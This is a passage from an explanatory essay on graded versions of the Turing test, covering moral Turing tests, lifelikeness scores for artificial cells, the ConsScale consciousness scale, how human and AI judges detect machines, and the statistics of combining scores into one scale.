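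The number depends on the programming language. Changing the language can lengthen or shorten each program by up to a fixed amount. This hardly matters for very long patterns, but the patterns in a test are short, so the change can be enough to put them in a different order.

The definition also works only for tasks with a definite answer. Nobody knows the shortest program for consoling a widow or passing as a thirteen-year-old, so the scale does not cover most of what happens in an imitation game.

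Even where the definition works, a system may solve harder problems and fail easier ones. The definition assigns each problem the same difficulty for every candidate, but a language model may have seen a complicated pattern thousands of times in training and never seen a simple one. A tester therefore has to check whether systems that solve problems of difficulty 28 also solve problems of difficulty 15.

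If they don't, a tester who still wants a single number can average over the tasks. Hernández-Orallo writes the average performance of a system $\pi$ on a set of tasks $M$ as

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\, \mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)]$ is the system's expected result on task $\mu$ and $p(\mu)$ is the weight of that task. Give the four levels in the table above weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from easiest to hardest. Candidate A then scores 0.7 and candidate C scores 0.5. Reverse the weights, so that the hardest level counts most, and A scores 0.3 while C still scores 0.5.

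## Graded tests of morality, lifelikeness and consciousness

The tasks on a ladder usually have right and wrong answers. Some researchers have applied Turing-style tests to properties with no set of correct answers, such as a machine's morality, an artificial cell's resemblance to a living one, and machine consciousness. To grade any of these properties, a tester needs a reference that clearly has it and judges who can detect differences in degree, and the property itself must come in degrees.

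### The less moral of two agents

In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test. Judges compare what a person and a machine say about moral questions, and the machine passes if they can't tell which is which. As in the imitation game, though, a machine can fail by being better than the human, since judges would soon identify one that returned every lost wallet.

Allen, Varner and Zinser added a comparative version of the Moral Turing Test. Judges compare a human and a machine and say which is less moral, instead of which is the machine. The machine passes if judges don't choose it more often than the human. The human therefore sets only a minimum standard, and a much more moral machine passes easily.

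The comparative test doesn't depend on a theory of ethics, since judges bring their own, but this makes some results hard to interpret. If one agent tells a dying man a comforting lie, the other tells him the truth, and the judges split evenly, the agents appear to be equally moral. Yet half the judges may think the lie was much worse, while the other half think the truth was.

Counting comparisons also leaves out how bad each act is. An agent that behaves slightly better than the human in nine cases and poisons someone in the tenth wins nine to one. A tester can fix this by refusing to pass any machine that does something seriously wrong, but that rule produces a pass or fail result instead of a grade.

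In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) object to moral Turing tests altogether, arguing that a test based on imitation is open to deception and can reward poor reasoning. They would rather verify the system itself, which means designing it to be transparent and to represent explicitly the norms behind its decisions. For example, suppose two care robots have never given a patient the wrong drug, but one checks the prescription every time and the other has been lucky. A judge who sees only their conduct will rate them the same, but an engineer who can inspect their decisions can tell them apart.

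That is a strong reason not to rely on a moral Turing test before putting a robot in a hospital. But verification is possible only for systems that represent their norms explicitly, which language models don't. Verification also shows only that a machine follows its norms, so someone still has to judge whether the norms are good.

### GPT-4 against the undergraduates

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, believed that nobody had systematically tried either version of the Moral Turing Test before. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Raters picked out the best student answers. GPT-4 answered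 the same questions in at most 600 characters, and the researchers kept its first answer to each.

A sample of 286 American adults then read the ten pairs of answers, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. For each pair, they said which answer or author was more virtuous, intelligent, fair and so on, or that they had no preference. Someone who preferred GPT-4 in five pairs and the student in three gave GPT-4 a lead of two, out of a possible ten.

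| Quality | GPT-4's average lead, in pairs out of ten |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | 3.0 |
| More rational | 2.4 |
| Reader agrees more | 2.1 |
| More trustworthy | 1.5 |
| More virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fairer | 1.1 |
| A better person | 1.1 |
| More compassionate | 0.0 |

Readers also rated GPT-4's answers about the same as the human ones on bias and emotion. Aharoni and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 passed the comparative test. They call the overall effect large, but their measure reflects how consistently readers favoured GPT-4, not by how much. Overall, the median reader favoured GPT-4 by 1.4 pairs out of ten.

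GPT-4's lead was widest for intelligence and rationality and much narrower for the moral qualities. Readers impressed by a well-argued answer may have rated it higher on most of the other qualities too. Ratings for the ten qualities did tend to be correlated. GPT-4's answers were also about a quarter longer than the students'.

More importantly, readers were comparing explanations, while the comparative test is meant to identify the less moral agent. A thief could explain very well why robbing a man at gunpoint is wrong, so the experiment's ranking of moral writing might be quite different from a ranking of conduct.

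In the second round, the researchers told readers that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Between 58 and 82 per cent of readers chose correctly, depending on the pair, with an average of 71 per cent. GPT-4 was nearly as easy to spot as ELIZA, which judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment identified 77 per cent of the time. Here, though, nobody had told GPT-4 to sound human, and readers couldn't ask it anything. The ten answers failed the original test even though they had passed the comparative one.

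Aharoni and colleagues suggest that readers may have recognised GPT-4's answers because they were better. Their own results count slightly against this. Readers preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly on the moral offences than on the broken conventions, but they identified them a little less often on the moral offences (70 per cent against 73). With only five acts of each kind, this isn't much evidence, but style seems at least as likely an explanation. When asked how the answers differed, 70 per cent of readers mentioned word choice, and the same share mentioned length.

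It was important to hide the source in the first round because judges who know it may base their ratings on their opinion of machines. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports an experiment in which people judged a choice made in a dilemma by either a human or an AI. The average morality rating was 62 for the human and 53 for the AI. Ratings of how wrong or permissible the choice was did not differ, so knowing whether the agent is a human or an AI seems to affect some moral judgments and not others.

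### Living cells as judges

Biologists who try to build cells from scratch have a problem like Turing's, because they have no agreed definition of life. *The imitation game* (Cronin, Krasnogor and colleagues, 2006) proposes a similar test for artificial chemical cells, or "chells". A natural cell acts as the judge and interacts, through a screening device, with a chell and another natural cell. The chell does well if the judge can't distinguish it from the natural cell.

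The conversation is chemical and might start with quorum sensing, in which bacteria release signal molecules and change their behaviour when the concentration shows that many neighbours are present. Later rounds could use mechanical forces on the cell's membrane or the exchange of genes. A chell that passes an early round may fail a later one, so the rounds also form a scale of difficulty, which grows as biologists learn more about cells. Cronin and colleagues offered the test as a thought experiment and doubted that anyone could carry out the ideal version soon.

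Lentini (2014), in *Integrating artificial with natural cells*, explained that having natural cells assess artificial cells was attractive because researchers' own assessments had been rather subjective. Lentini also thought such a test could measure how lifelike an artificial cell is without settling whether it is alive.

### Thirty-nine per cent lifelike

Lentini, Noël Yeh and colleagues (2017), in *Two-Way Chemical Communication between Artificial and Natural Cells*, put this into practice with *Vibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that glows when it senses enough of its own kind nearby. Their artificial cells contained protein-making machinery from another bacterium and genes that let them detect the signal from *V. fischeri* and release one in reply. When the researchers added these cells to a sparse culture of *V. fischeri*, the bacteria glowed much as they do among natural neighbours.

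The researchers then looked for a more exact measure. Damiano and Stano (2020), in *On the “Life-Likeness” of Synthetic Cells*, explain the calculation:

1. Take the activity of the genes in *V. fischeri* cells that are communicating with one another as the benchmark.
2. Put *V. fischeri* with artificial cells that can't reply. The activity of 175 genes differs from the benchmark.
3. Put *V. fischeri* with artificial cells that do reply. Now only 107 genes differ.
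4. Work out what share of the differences the reply has removed:

$$\frac{175 - 107}{175} = \frac{68}{175} \approx 39\%$$

On this scale, an artificial cell that sends no signal scores zero, and one whose effect on the bacteria matches that of a real neighbour scores 100. Chemistry World's *Chemical communication offers a way to determine how lifelike an artificial cell is* gives the result as 39 per cent lifelike, then corrects "lifelike" to "*V. fischeri*-like".

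The correction is needed because a different species of bacterium might have produced a different score. The score also depends on the zero point. If the silent cells had changed 250 genes instead, the same replying cells, with 107, would have scored 57 per cent. Because the formula uses only totals, it gives the same 39 per cent to a reply that removes 68 differences and to one that removes 90 but causes 22 new ones, even though the second disturbs the neighbouring cells in new ways.

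Damiano and Stano mainly object that the score depends only on what the bacteria receive. The cells in the experiment made two proteins from their genes, using about a hundred ready-made components supplied by the researchers. Damiano and Stano imagine a simpler cell that makes only one of the proteins and gets the other ready-made, and a far more complex cell that makes all of its own machinery. No one can yet build the complex cell. If all three sent the same signal, all three would score 39 per cent.

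Bich (2020), in *Interactive Models in Synthetic Biology*, adds that the bacteria would respond just as well if the experimenter added the signal molecule by hand. A 2009 experiment, which Damiano and Stano also describe, comes close to this. Researchers ran a sugar-forming reaction inside tiny fatty bubbles that contained no genes. Some of the products leaked out, reacted with borate in the liquid and set off a response in *Vibrio harveyi*.

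Bacteria have one advantage over human judges, who can become suspicious after reading about artificial cells in the news. But bacteria can't choose a better test. Their receptors detect certain molecules, regardless of where those molecules came from.

Damiano and Stano propose comparing the inner organisation of an artificial cell with that of a system that continually produces its own components. Nobody has specified the network for this comparison, so they can only guess that the 2017 cells would score below 1 per cent. The comparison also relies on a theory of what life is, which the imitation game was meant to avoid. They accept this, but reply that biologists understand single cells much better than anyone understands human intelligence, so relying on a theory is less risky here than it was for Turing.

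Elani and Seddon (2023), in *What it means to be alive*, report a consensus that synthetic cells are not yet alive. A cell can therefore be 39 per cent lifelike without being alive to any degree.

### Thirteen levels of machine consciousness

Some researchers have used a scale to rank consciousness without using judges. Arrabales Moreno, Ledezma Espino and Sanchis de Miguel (2008), in *ConsScale*, reject the idea that consciousness is all-or-nothing and propose a single series of levels for artificial agents. Each level has criteria for how an agent is built and how it behaves. Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Levels of Consciousness*, on the project's website, lists thirteen levels, from −1, for things too poorly defined to count as agents, to 11. Level 8 is for agents with empathy and level 9 is for social agents.

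The order follows how consciousness seems to develop in children and to have evolved. That is a reasonable source of ideas, but machines don't have to acquire abilities in the same order as animals. Conscious Robots concedes that the best order is an open question.

An agent also gets a score from 0 to 1,000. If $L_i$, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the agent meets the criteria for level $i$, the score is

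$$\text{CQS} = \frac{e^{C^5/K} - 1}{10}, \qquad C = \sum_{i=2}^{11} \left(\frac{L_i}{i-1}\right)^2$$

where $K$ is 0.97062765, a value that makes the top score come out at 1,000. Levels −1, 0 and 1 all score zero.

| Levels that the agent meets in full | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 only | 0.18 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 to 8 | 341 |
| 2 to 10 | 746 |
| 2 to 11 | 1,000 |
| 3 to 11, but not 2 | 0.005 |

Moving from level 2 to level 3 adds about two points to the score, while moving from level 10 to level 11 adds 254. These differences come from the choice of an exponential function and a fifth power, not from measurements of agents, so the score is an ordinal scale that looks more precise than it is.

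The agent in the last row skips a step, so it scores less than an agent that meets only one level, even though it meets nine. Conscious Robots explains that the formula is designed to stop high marks on the upper levels from making up for poor marks lower down. Testers had to check for Guttman's condition, but ConsScale builds it into the formula, so any agent that breaks it scores close to zero.

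ConsScale's levels describe abilities, and its developers take a purely functional approach that leaves subjective experience aside. In *Criteria for Consciousness in Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis call experience virtually unreachable by classic empirical methods. The scale may well be useful for describing how sophisticated an agent is. Whether a more sophisticated agent is also more conscious is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about whether the question makes sense.

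### Whether one thing can be more conscious than another

Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in 2016, in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?*, that it is a mistake to arrange states of consciousness on one line. Their case has roughly this form:

1. If consciousness came in levels, one could put people in order by how conscious they are, as one can by age, height or blood pressure.
2. The features of conscious states don't rise and fall together.
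3. So there is no such order.

Examples support the second premise. The University of Cambridge's *Levels of Consciousness / Visual Bandwidth*, a short summary of the paper, accepts that states from coma to wakefulness fall roughly on a line, but lists dreaming sleep, sleepwalking and the vegetative state as conditions that don't fit on it. A dreamer can have vivid experiences while hardly reacting to the room, and a sleepwalker can open a door and go downstairs with apparently very little awareness, so it is hard to say which is more conscious. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen would describe each state by its position on several dimensions, and Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, do the same for animals.

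Hohwy also argues, as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016), that a person is always either conscious or not, and that what varies is how much they are conscious of and what they do with it. Ownership works the same way, since someone with three houses owns more than someone with one but isn't more of an owner.

In *Degrees of Consciousness*, the philosopher Andrew Lee argues that the usual objections to a graded view fail, that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of it is true, and that most theories imply that it does. Integrated information theory, for example, treats consciousness as a quantity, so one system can have more of it than another. Jonkisz, Wierzchoń and Binder (2017) also defend a graded view, though they sympathise with using several dimensions. They admit that a graded view can have odd consequences, such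 as giving a little consciousness to every organism and even to primitive machines.

Defenders of degrees answer each of the arguments against them. A capacity can have an either-or boundary at the bottom and still come in degrees above it. A road is either perfectly straight or not, but some crooked roads are much more crooked than others. States that vary on several dimensions can still be partly ranked. If being awake ranks above dreaming and sleepwalking on every dimension, and both of those rank above coma, then the only pair that can't be ranked is dreaming and sleepwalking.

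The dispute about the either-or argument therefore depends on whether being conscious of more amounts to being more conscious. Hohwy thinks it doesn't, and Lee can say that on many theories it does. Testing machines can't settle this, because both sides would expect the same behaviour. The argument from dimensions is a more serious problem for graded tests. A scale such as ConsScale has to place every pair of agents in order, and even if Lee is right that consciousness comes in degrees, some pairs may have no order.

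### Where grading fits

Moral conduct suits grading best of the three properties. One act can plainly be worse than another, and people compare acts all the time. They also judge the conduct itself, whereas a bacterium in a lifelikeness test responds to a signal and a ConsScale assessor checks off abilities. A philosopher who thinks morality depends only on motives would disagree, because judges can't see motives. There is no agreed standard for moral grades, so each one should come with a description of the panel that gave it.

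Lifelikeness has the clearest reference, since nobody doubts that *V. fischeri* is alive, and the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. If an engineer's next artificial cell scores 60 instead of 39, the engineer has learned something useful about its signals. But the score measures only likeness, and may rise to 100 without the cell coming any closer to being alive.

Of the three capacities, consciousness is the least suited to grading. A person who is awake is an uncontroversial reference, but it is unclear whether consciousness comes in degrees, and behaviour is a poor guide to them if it does. Hohwy proposes brain imaging for some patients with severe brain injuries, because doctors at the bedside may not be able to tell whether a patient hears a familiar voice or only noise. Language models, by contrast, have learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of experience and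 can produce convincing ones whether or not they have any experience.

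## The judge as the measuring instrument

Human judges can ask a machine about anything, unlike the bacteria that judge artificial cells. But people also miss things, and a candidate's score depends on what they notice. Rathi, Bergen and Jones point out that a Turing test is therefore also a test of the judge.

### What judges ask about

Jones and Bergen classified the questions that judges asked in their 2024 test with a single hidden party. About 36 per cent of judges made small talk, for instance about the other party's day. A quarter asked about opinions, experiences or humour, and 13 per cent tested knowledge or reasoning. When judges explained their verdicts, 43 per cent of their reasons were about linguistic style, such as spelling, capital letters and tone. Another 24 per cent were about social or emotional qualities, and only 10 per cent were about knowledge or reasoning. These shares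 are rough, since the two people who labelled the reasons agreed on only about half of the labels.

GPT-4's instructions covered the same cues, telling it to type mostly in lowercase, misspell words, say little and admit to being bad at maths. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt because it had done best in an earlier study, so GPT-4's score partly reflects how well the prompt matched judges' ideas of what people are like. Those ideas also counted against some real people. Judges who called a party a machine, rightly or wrongly, often said it was forcing a persona or being too informal.

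The reasons people give for their choices aren't always what led to them. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short answers to questions about stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Human judges and GPT-5 saw two answers about the same story, one by a person and one by a GPT model, chose between them and explained the choice. The study then identified which features of the text, such as length, typos and punctuation, predicted the human judges' choices and which predicted GPT-5's. People's explanations matched the features that predicted their choices better than GPT-5's did. This makes the percentages above more believable, but it is a reason for caution about HAL's rating scale, whose statements came from reasons GPT-5 gave.

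### Which judges do better

Judges in the 2024 test were right about 60 per cent of the time. Those who asked about logic or maths were right 78 per cent of the time, and those who asked about human experiences were right 75 per cent of the time. Judges who accused the other party of being a machine did best, at 80 per cent, but they had probably already made up their minds. The figure for logic and maths comes from at most about fifty games, and more careful judges may have been more likely to ask such questions.

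Neither knowing about language models nor using chatbots often made judges more accurate. Younger judges were more accurate, but *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the later three-party test found no consistent effect of age. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since confident judges were more often right about ELIZA but more often wrong about real people.

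Some evidence suggests that expertise helps. In Zhang and colleagues' language tasks, 33 AI experts recognised machine answers better than other judges did but were no better at recognising human ones. Training with feedback brought a small improvement that wasn't statistically significant.

The wording of the question seems to matter more than one would expect. Zhao and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers, one from an AI and one from a person, and asked some judges which came from the AI and others which came from the person. The two questions are equivalent, but with GPT-5's answers, judges' $d'$ (0 means guessing) was 0.77 when they looked for the AI and only 0.27 when they looked for the human. Perhaps people have a clearer picture of how a chatbot writes than of how a person does.

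*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland in which judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The researchers had predicted that the local language and culture would give the model away.

For a judge, having good questions in the transcript seems to matter more than asking them. Rathi and colleagues found that people who only read transcripts of earlier interrogations did about as well as the people who had conducted them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, readers did much worse than live judges, but the readers saw ordinary chats in which nobody was trying to catch a machine.

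### Human-likeness or intelligence

If judges decide by spelling and humour, their verdicts rank candidates by how human they seem. Sugawara and Tsugita summarise a broader version of this complaint, which Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made in 1995: when a machine passes, nobody can tell whether it was intelligent or the judge failed to ask informative questions. The test also rewards machines for faking human weaknesses. One Loebner Prize winner would mistype a word, backspace and correct it at human speed.

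One reply is that judges could probe harder. The rules allow it, and the language models that judged Mitropolsky and colleagues' games often asked about subjects such as mathematics or science.

Hard questions help a judge catch machines, but whether they make the score a better measure of intelligence depends on the candidate. When programs knew less than people, passing as human under hard questions was a sign of ability. Judges are more likely to catch a current model because its answers are too good than because they are poor, and some judges in the 2024 test cited "knowing too much" as a reason.

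Proudfoot replies differently, arguing that intelligence partly depends on how observers respond. Sugawara and Tsugita explain this view by comparing it to a simple theory of colour, on which a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. On the matching theory of intelligence, a machine is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. The judge's impression is then part of what intelligence is, so it cannot be a distorted reading of something else.

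Proudfoot's account of intelligence needs an average interrogator, but in Jones and Bergen's later test, undergraduates and Prolific participants differed by 20 percentage points in how often they judged Llama with a persona to be human. The account also needs judges to report whether the candidate appears intelligent. Jones and Bergen's judges reported whether it appeared human, and a candidate can seem human by being careless about capital letters. So even if Proudfoot is right about intelligence, these fooling rates don't measure it.

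### Questions only a human could answer

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that the most revealing questions aren't the hard ones. They are questions like how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, on a scale from 0 to 10, or how good a pen would be as a weapon. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have a vast web of unconscious associations, which they get from living with a human body in a human culture. This is why they recognise the word "butter" faster just after seeing "bread".
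2. Some questions draw directly on these associations, and people's answers to them follow a pattern.
3. A judge can put such questions to a sample of people before the game and learn the pattern.
4. A machine that hasn't lived a human life won't match the pattern, so the judge will catch it, however intelligent it is.

French compared the Turing test to one used on an imaginary island where seagulls are the only things that fly. The islanders say a thing can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so aeroplanes and bats fail. Their test is good for identifying seagulls, and French thought the Turing test was good for identifying human intelligence, which is narrower than intelligence in general. A scale built on French's questions would measure how much of human experience a candidate shares.

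Language models make the fourth step much less secure. French assumed that a machine would have to get these associations by living, but people have written about bread and butter, bad brand names and improvised weapons for centuries, and a model can learn at least some of the associations from that writing.

Zhang and colleagues' word-association task comes closest to testing French's idea. Human judges could hardly tell a person's association from a machine's, but unlike French's judge, they hadn't studied people's answers in advance. A simple program that learned from labelled examples did far better than the human judges, and it still beat them on machines left out of its training. So French may have been right that the associations contain a detectable difference, at least for the older models in that study.

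This doesn't show that the difference comes from a lack of lived experience. The program may have learned the habits of particular models, and it was almost perfect when it analysed associations with the same software that had generated them. A better trial would ask a large group of people and current models a few hundred of French's questions, then check whether any model's answers are further from the average than an ordinary person's.

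### Machines on the bench

Zhang and colleagues trained similar programs for their other tasks. The table compares these programs with human judges on imitation detectability, where 0.5 means that the judge is guessing. The programs' scores for objects and eye movements come from *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study.

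| Task | Human judges | Trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Conversation | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Objects | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Eye movements | 0.57 | 0.80 |

In the conversation task, the program saw one sentence at a time, while people read the whole exchange. But the programs had trained on far more examples. When Zhang and colleagues gave them only as many examples as people got in the feedback experiment, people did better on captions, the programs did better on word association, and the two were about even on conversation.

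The eye-movement result is the most worrying for anyone who uses the human judges' scores to measure the machines. As a check, the researchers laid the same eye movements over different pictures, and human judges scored 50 per cent. People mostly can't read eye movements, so a program could fool them without achieving much.

Changing the judge can move a system from one end of a ranking to the other. Among the chatbots in the conversation task, Blenderbot was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the trained program.

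Hager and colleagues found something similar when they gave AI judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party test and asked them to pick the conversation with the human. The human figures come from the people who played the games.

| Judge | All games | Machine had no persona | Machine had a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |

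The best judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how predictable the words are. It scored 89 per cent, and the personas made little difference to its score. But it identified ELIZA as a machine only 59 per cent of the time, while Opus and GPT-5.5 did so in every game. Ranking the machines by how often they fooled GPTZero would therefore put ELIZA, a script from the 1960s, first.

Newer judges generally did better, though they may have seen the older candidates' writing in training. GPT-3.5 was right only 40 per cent of the time.

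Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, concludes that a degree of indistinguishability belongs to the system, the observer and the procedure together. He defines it as

$$I = 1 - |2a - 1|$$

where $a$ is the judge's accuracy in a two-way choice. A judge who is right half the time gives a score of 1, and one who is always right, or always wrong, gives 0. On Hager and colleagues' figures, the same machines score 0.91 with human judges, 0.44 with Opus and 0.21 with GPTZero. Brunet suggests that a tester can report the average over a class of judges or the result from the strongest one. A website worried about its users being fooled would want the first number, and one choosing a detector would want the second.

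Even the 0.91 overstates how well the machines did, because it combines two results that cancel out. People were right well over half the time about machines without personas and well under half the time about machines with them. Scored separately, the groups get 0.63 and 0.80.

Zhao and colleagues describe the same gap as a difference between the information a text contains and the information a judge picks up. A simple statistical model with a dozen features, including length and punctuation, distinguished GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5 per cent accuracy, so the texts contained enough information to tell them apart. GPT-5 as judge picked up most of it, with a $d'$ of about 2. GPT-4 did badly when judging answers from its own generation of models. It tended to choose the longer answer both when asked which was the AI's, which was correct, and when asked which was the human's, which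 was wrong.

### Judges who lean one way

*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reported in October on a study in which seven chatbots identified AI participants only three times in 98 tests. This may not conflict with Opus's 78 per cent. A judge can miss machines because it can't see any difference or because it is reluctant to say "machine". To tell which, we need to know how many real people the judge calls machines. Opus had to choose one transcript from each pair, so reluctance couldn't lower its score.

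AI models that judge speech can be biased towards calling it human or towards calling it machine. Li and colleagues had nine models judge their recorded conversations. The models averaged 45 per cent accuracy, against 73 per cent for people, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 per cent. Several called most of the conversations human, and another called most of them machine.

Examiners have the same problem with strict and generous markers, and they have a statistical remedy called the many-facet Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In its simplest form, for yes-or-no verdicts, it says

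$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - \alpha$$

where $P$ is the chance that a particular judge calls a particular candidate human, $\theta$ is the candidate's level and $\alpha$ is the judge's severity. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. For ratings, the model adds terms for the dimension and for each step of the scale.

Suppose a trusting judge and a suspicious judge each question the human reference 100 times. The trusting judge also questions candidate X, and the suspicious judge questions candidate Y. The numbers are invented, and the two in brackets are the model's predictions for pairings that never took place.

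| Party | Trusting judge says "human" | Suspicious judge says "human" | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.10 |
| Candidate X | 75 of 100 | (25 of 100) | 0 |
| Candidate Y | (86 of 100) | 40 of 100 | 0.69 |

X has the higher raw rate, 75% to Y's 40%, but we can use the reference to correct for the difference between the judges. The trusting judge's odds of calling the reference human are 9 to 1, and the suspicious judge's are 1 to 1. The logarithms of these odds are 2.20 and 0, so the judges differ in severity by 2.20, which we can split into −1.10 for the trusting judge and +1.10 for the suspicious one. A system's level is the logarithm of its odds plus its judge's severity. X's level is 1.10 − 1.10 = 0, and Y's is −0.41 + 1.10 = 0.69. Y is therefore the better imitator, and the model predicts that it would beat X with either judge.

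The correction works only because both judges met the same reference. Otherwise, a generous judge and a convincing candidate would produce the same scores, so the judges have to meet the same people or large enough samples of similar ones. The model can't use verdicts from a judge who calls everyone human, because they don't help tell the candidates apart.

The model also gives each judge a single severity for all candidates. Blenderbot breaks this assumption, because people were unusually easy on it and the trained program was unusually hard on it. A tester would notice the poor fit if the panel included both people and the program, but not if it included only people.

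A cue that misleads every judge alike is worse. Suppose X starts typing in lowercase and making spelling mistakes, and this multiplies its odds of being called human by four with both judges. The trusting judge now calls it human 92 per cent of the time and the suspicious one 57 per cent. X's level rises from 0 to 1.39, above the human reference, and the model fits perfectly. The fit would be the same whether X had become more human or had found a trick, because $\theta$ absorbs anything that shifts all the judges equally.

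Hager and colleagues' personas lowered accuracy by 29 points for people, 36 for GPT-5.5 and 37 for Opus, so a panel of these three would have agreed that the personas made the machines more human. GPTZero was the only judge that wasn't fooled, but it would have disagreed with the other three, and a tester might have dropped it for poor fit.

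## Whether one scale can hold the property

The Rasch model allows for strict and generous judges, but it still gives each candidate one level, as a fooling rate, an average rank or an Elo rating does. Putting candidates on one scale assumes that any two of them are comparable, so that either one is ahead or they are tied, and that these comparisons are transitive, so that they form a single order. Transitivity sometimes failed when language models imitated one another. Any two numbers can be ordered, whatever they stand for, so giving candidates scores doesn't guarantee that the candidates themselves have an order.

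### Neither ahead nor level

Suppose that judges score three programs on conversation and planning, each from 0 to 10.

| Program | Conversation | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 3 |
| Y | 5 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

X and Y both beat Z at everything. X converses better than Y, but Y plans better than X. Unless we know more, we can only say that one program ranks at least as high as another if it scores at least as high on every dimension:

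$$A \succeq B \quad \text{if} \quad a_i \ge b_i \ \text{ for every dimension } i$$

Mathematicians call this relation a partial order. It is transitive, but it leaves X and Y unordered. A single scale needs a total order, which ranks every pair. Two total orders, X-Y-Z and Y-X-Z, fit these scores equally well.

Calling X and Y equal doesn't help. Suppose X's conversation score rises from 8 to 9 while its other score stays at 3. The new version is better than the old one, so if the old one were equal to Y, the new one would be better than Y. But the new version is no easier to compare with Y than the old one was.

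Testers who want one number usually add up the scores. With equal weights, X beats Y by 11 to 10, and Z gets 6. If planning counts double, Y beats X by 15 to 14, and Z gets 8. X comes out ahead of Y if conversation carries more than 40 per cent of the weight. A company looking for a help-desk assistant might well give it more than that, one that needs deliveries scheduled would probably give it less, and neither would be making a mistake. A more complex formula won't settle the matter either, because the two dimensions rank the systems differently, as two judges might, and Arrow's theorem applies to them too.

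### Adding up ordinal scores

Even if everyone agrees that conversation and planning matter equally, either X or Y can have the higher total. If the planning scale is ordinal, the scores 2, 3 and 5 mean only that Z plans worst, X better and Y best, and the scores 2, 3 and 9 would mean the same. But changing the 5 to a 9 raises Y's total from 10 to 14 while X's stays at 11, so Y overtakes X although no one's judgment of any program has changed.

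The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who introduced the terms "ordinal scale" and "interval scale" in 1946, held that a calculation suits a scale if its result still holds after any relabelling the scale allows. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order, so medians suit it but, strictly speaking, sums and averages do not. Stevens admitted that averaging ordinal scores often gives useful results anyway.

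Joel Michell, another psychologist, sees a deeper problem. He argues that psychologists have mostly assumed that mental abilities are quantities when they ought to test this. He calls it "the psychometricians' fallacy" to conclude that something is a quantity because it can be ordered. If he is right, there may be no true distance between a 3 and a 5 for planning, and a better test couldn't find one. The totals of 11 and 10 would then be meaningless rather than just imprecise.

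Even if planning and conversation are each scored on an interval scale, a tester who adds the scores still has to decide how many points of conversation a point of planning is worth. Counting planning in half-points doubles every planning score, which has the same effect as doubling its weight, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone has fixed the units. Hernández-Orallo warns that if one task gives results from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate the average. He adds that this isn't necessarily wrong, for instance if both results are in euros.

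Hernández-Orallo also lists ways to combine results without adding them. A tester can rank systems by their best result, which puts X first with 8, or by their worst, which puts Y first with 5 to X's 3. But these rules still compare a planning score with a conversation score. If the tester relabels the planning levels as 6, 7 and 8, X's worst result becomes 7 while Y's stays at 5, so X now ranks first by worst result.

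X and Y both beat Z under any relabelling and any choice of positive weights. The total is therefore reliable for pairs like these, but it isn't needed to rank them. For a pair like X and Y, the total mostly reflects the tester's choice of weights and labels.

### Keeping the dimensions apart

The alternative is to publish the separate scores as a profile instead of adding them up. Colby reported twelve dimensions this way, which showed PARRY's programmers what to fix.

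The case for profiles is stronger for machines than for people. Hernández-Orallo and the computer scientist David Dowe have promoted universal psychometrics, the idea of measuring people, animals and machines with the same kinds of test. Ordinary psychometrics depends on facts about humans, such as the population average that defines an IQ of 100. Machines have no comparable average, since anyone could lower it by running a million copies of a bad program.

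Machines can also be far more uneven than people, as Feigenbaum's expert systems were. Hernández-Orallo wants tests of general systems to measure abilities rather than performance on particular tasks. Universal psychometrics doesn't rule out a single score, and he and Dowe proposed a universal intelligence test in 2010. But a test taken by a wider range of agents is likely to produce more pairs like X and Y.

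Birch, Schnell and Clayton apply the same reasoning to animal consciousness. Their five dimensions are richness of perception, richness of evaluation (how good or bad things feel), unity at one moment, continuity over time, and a sense of self. An octopus, which has much of its nervous system in its arms, might have rich perception but little unity. A crow, which hides food and returns for it later, might have strong continuity. Asking which is more conscious is like asking whether X beats Y. Even a single dimension may contain several, because an animal can have excellent eyesight and a poor sense of smell.

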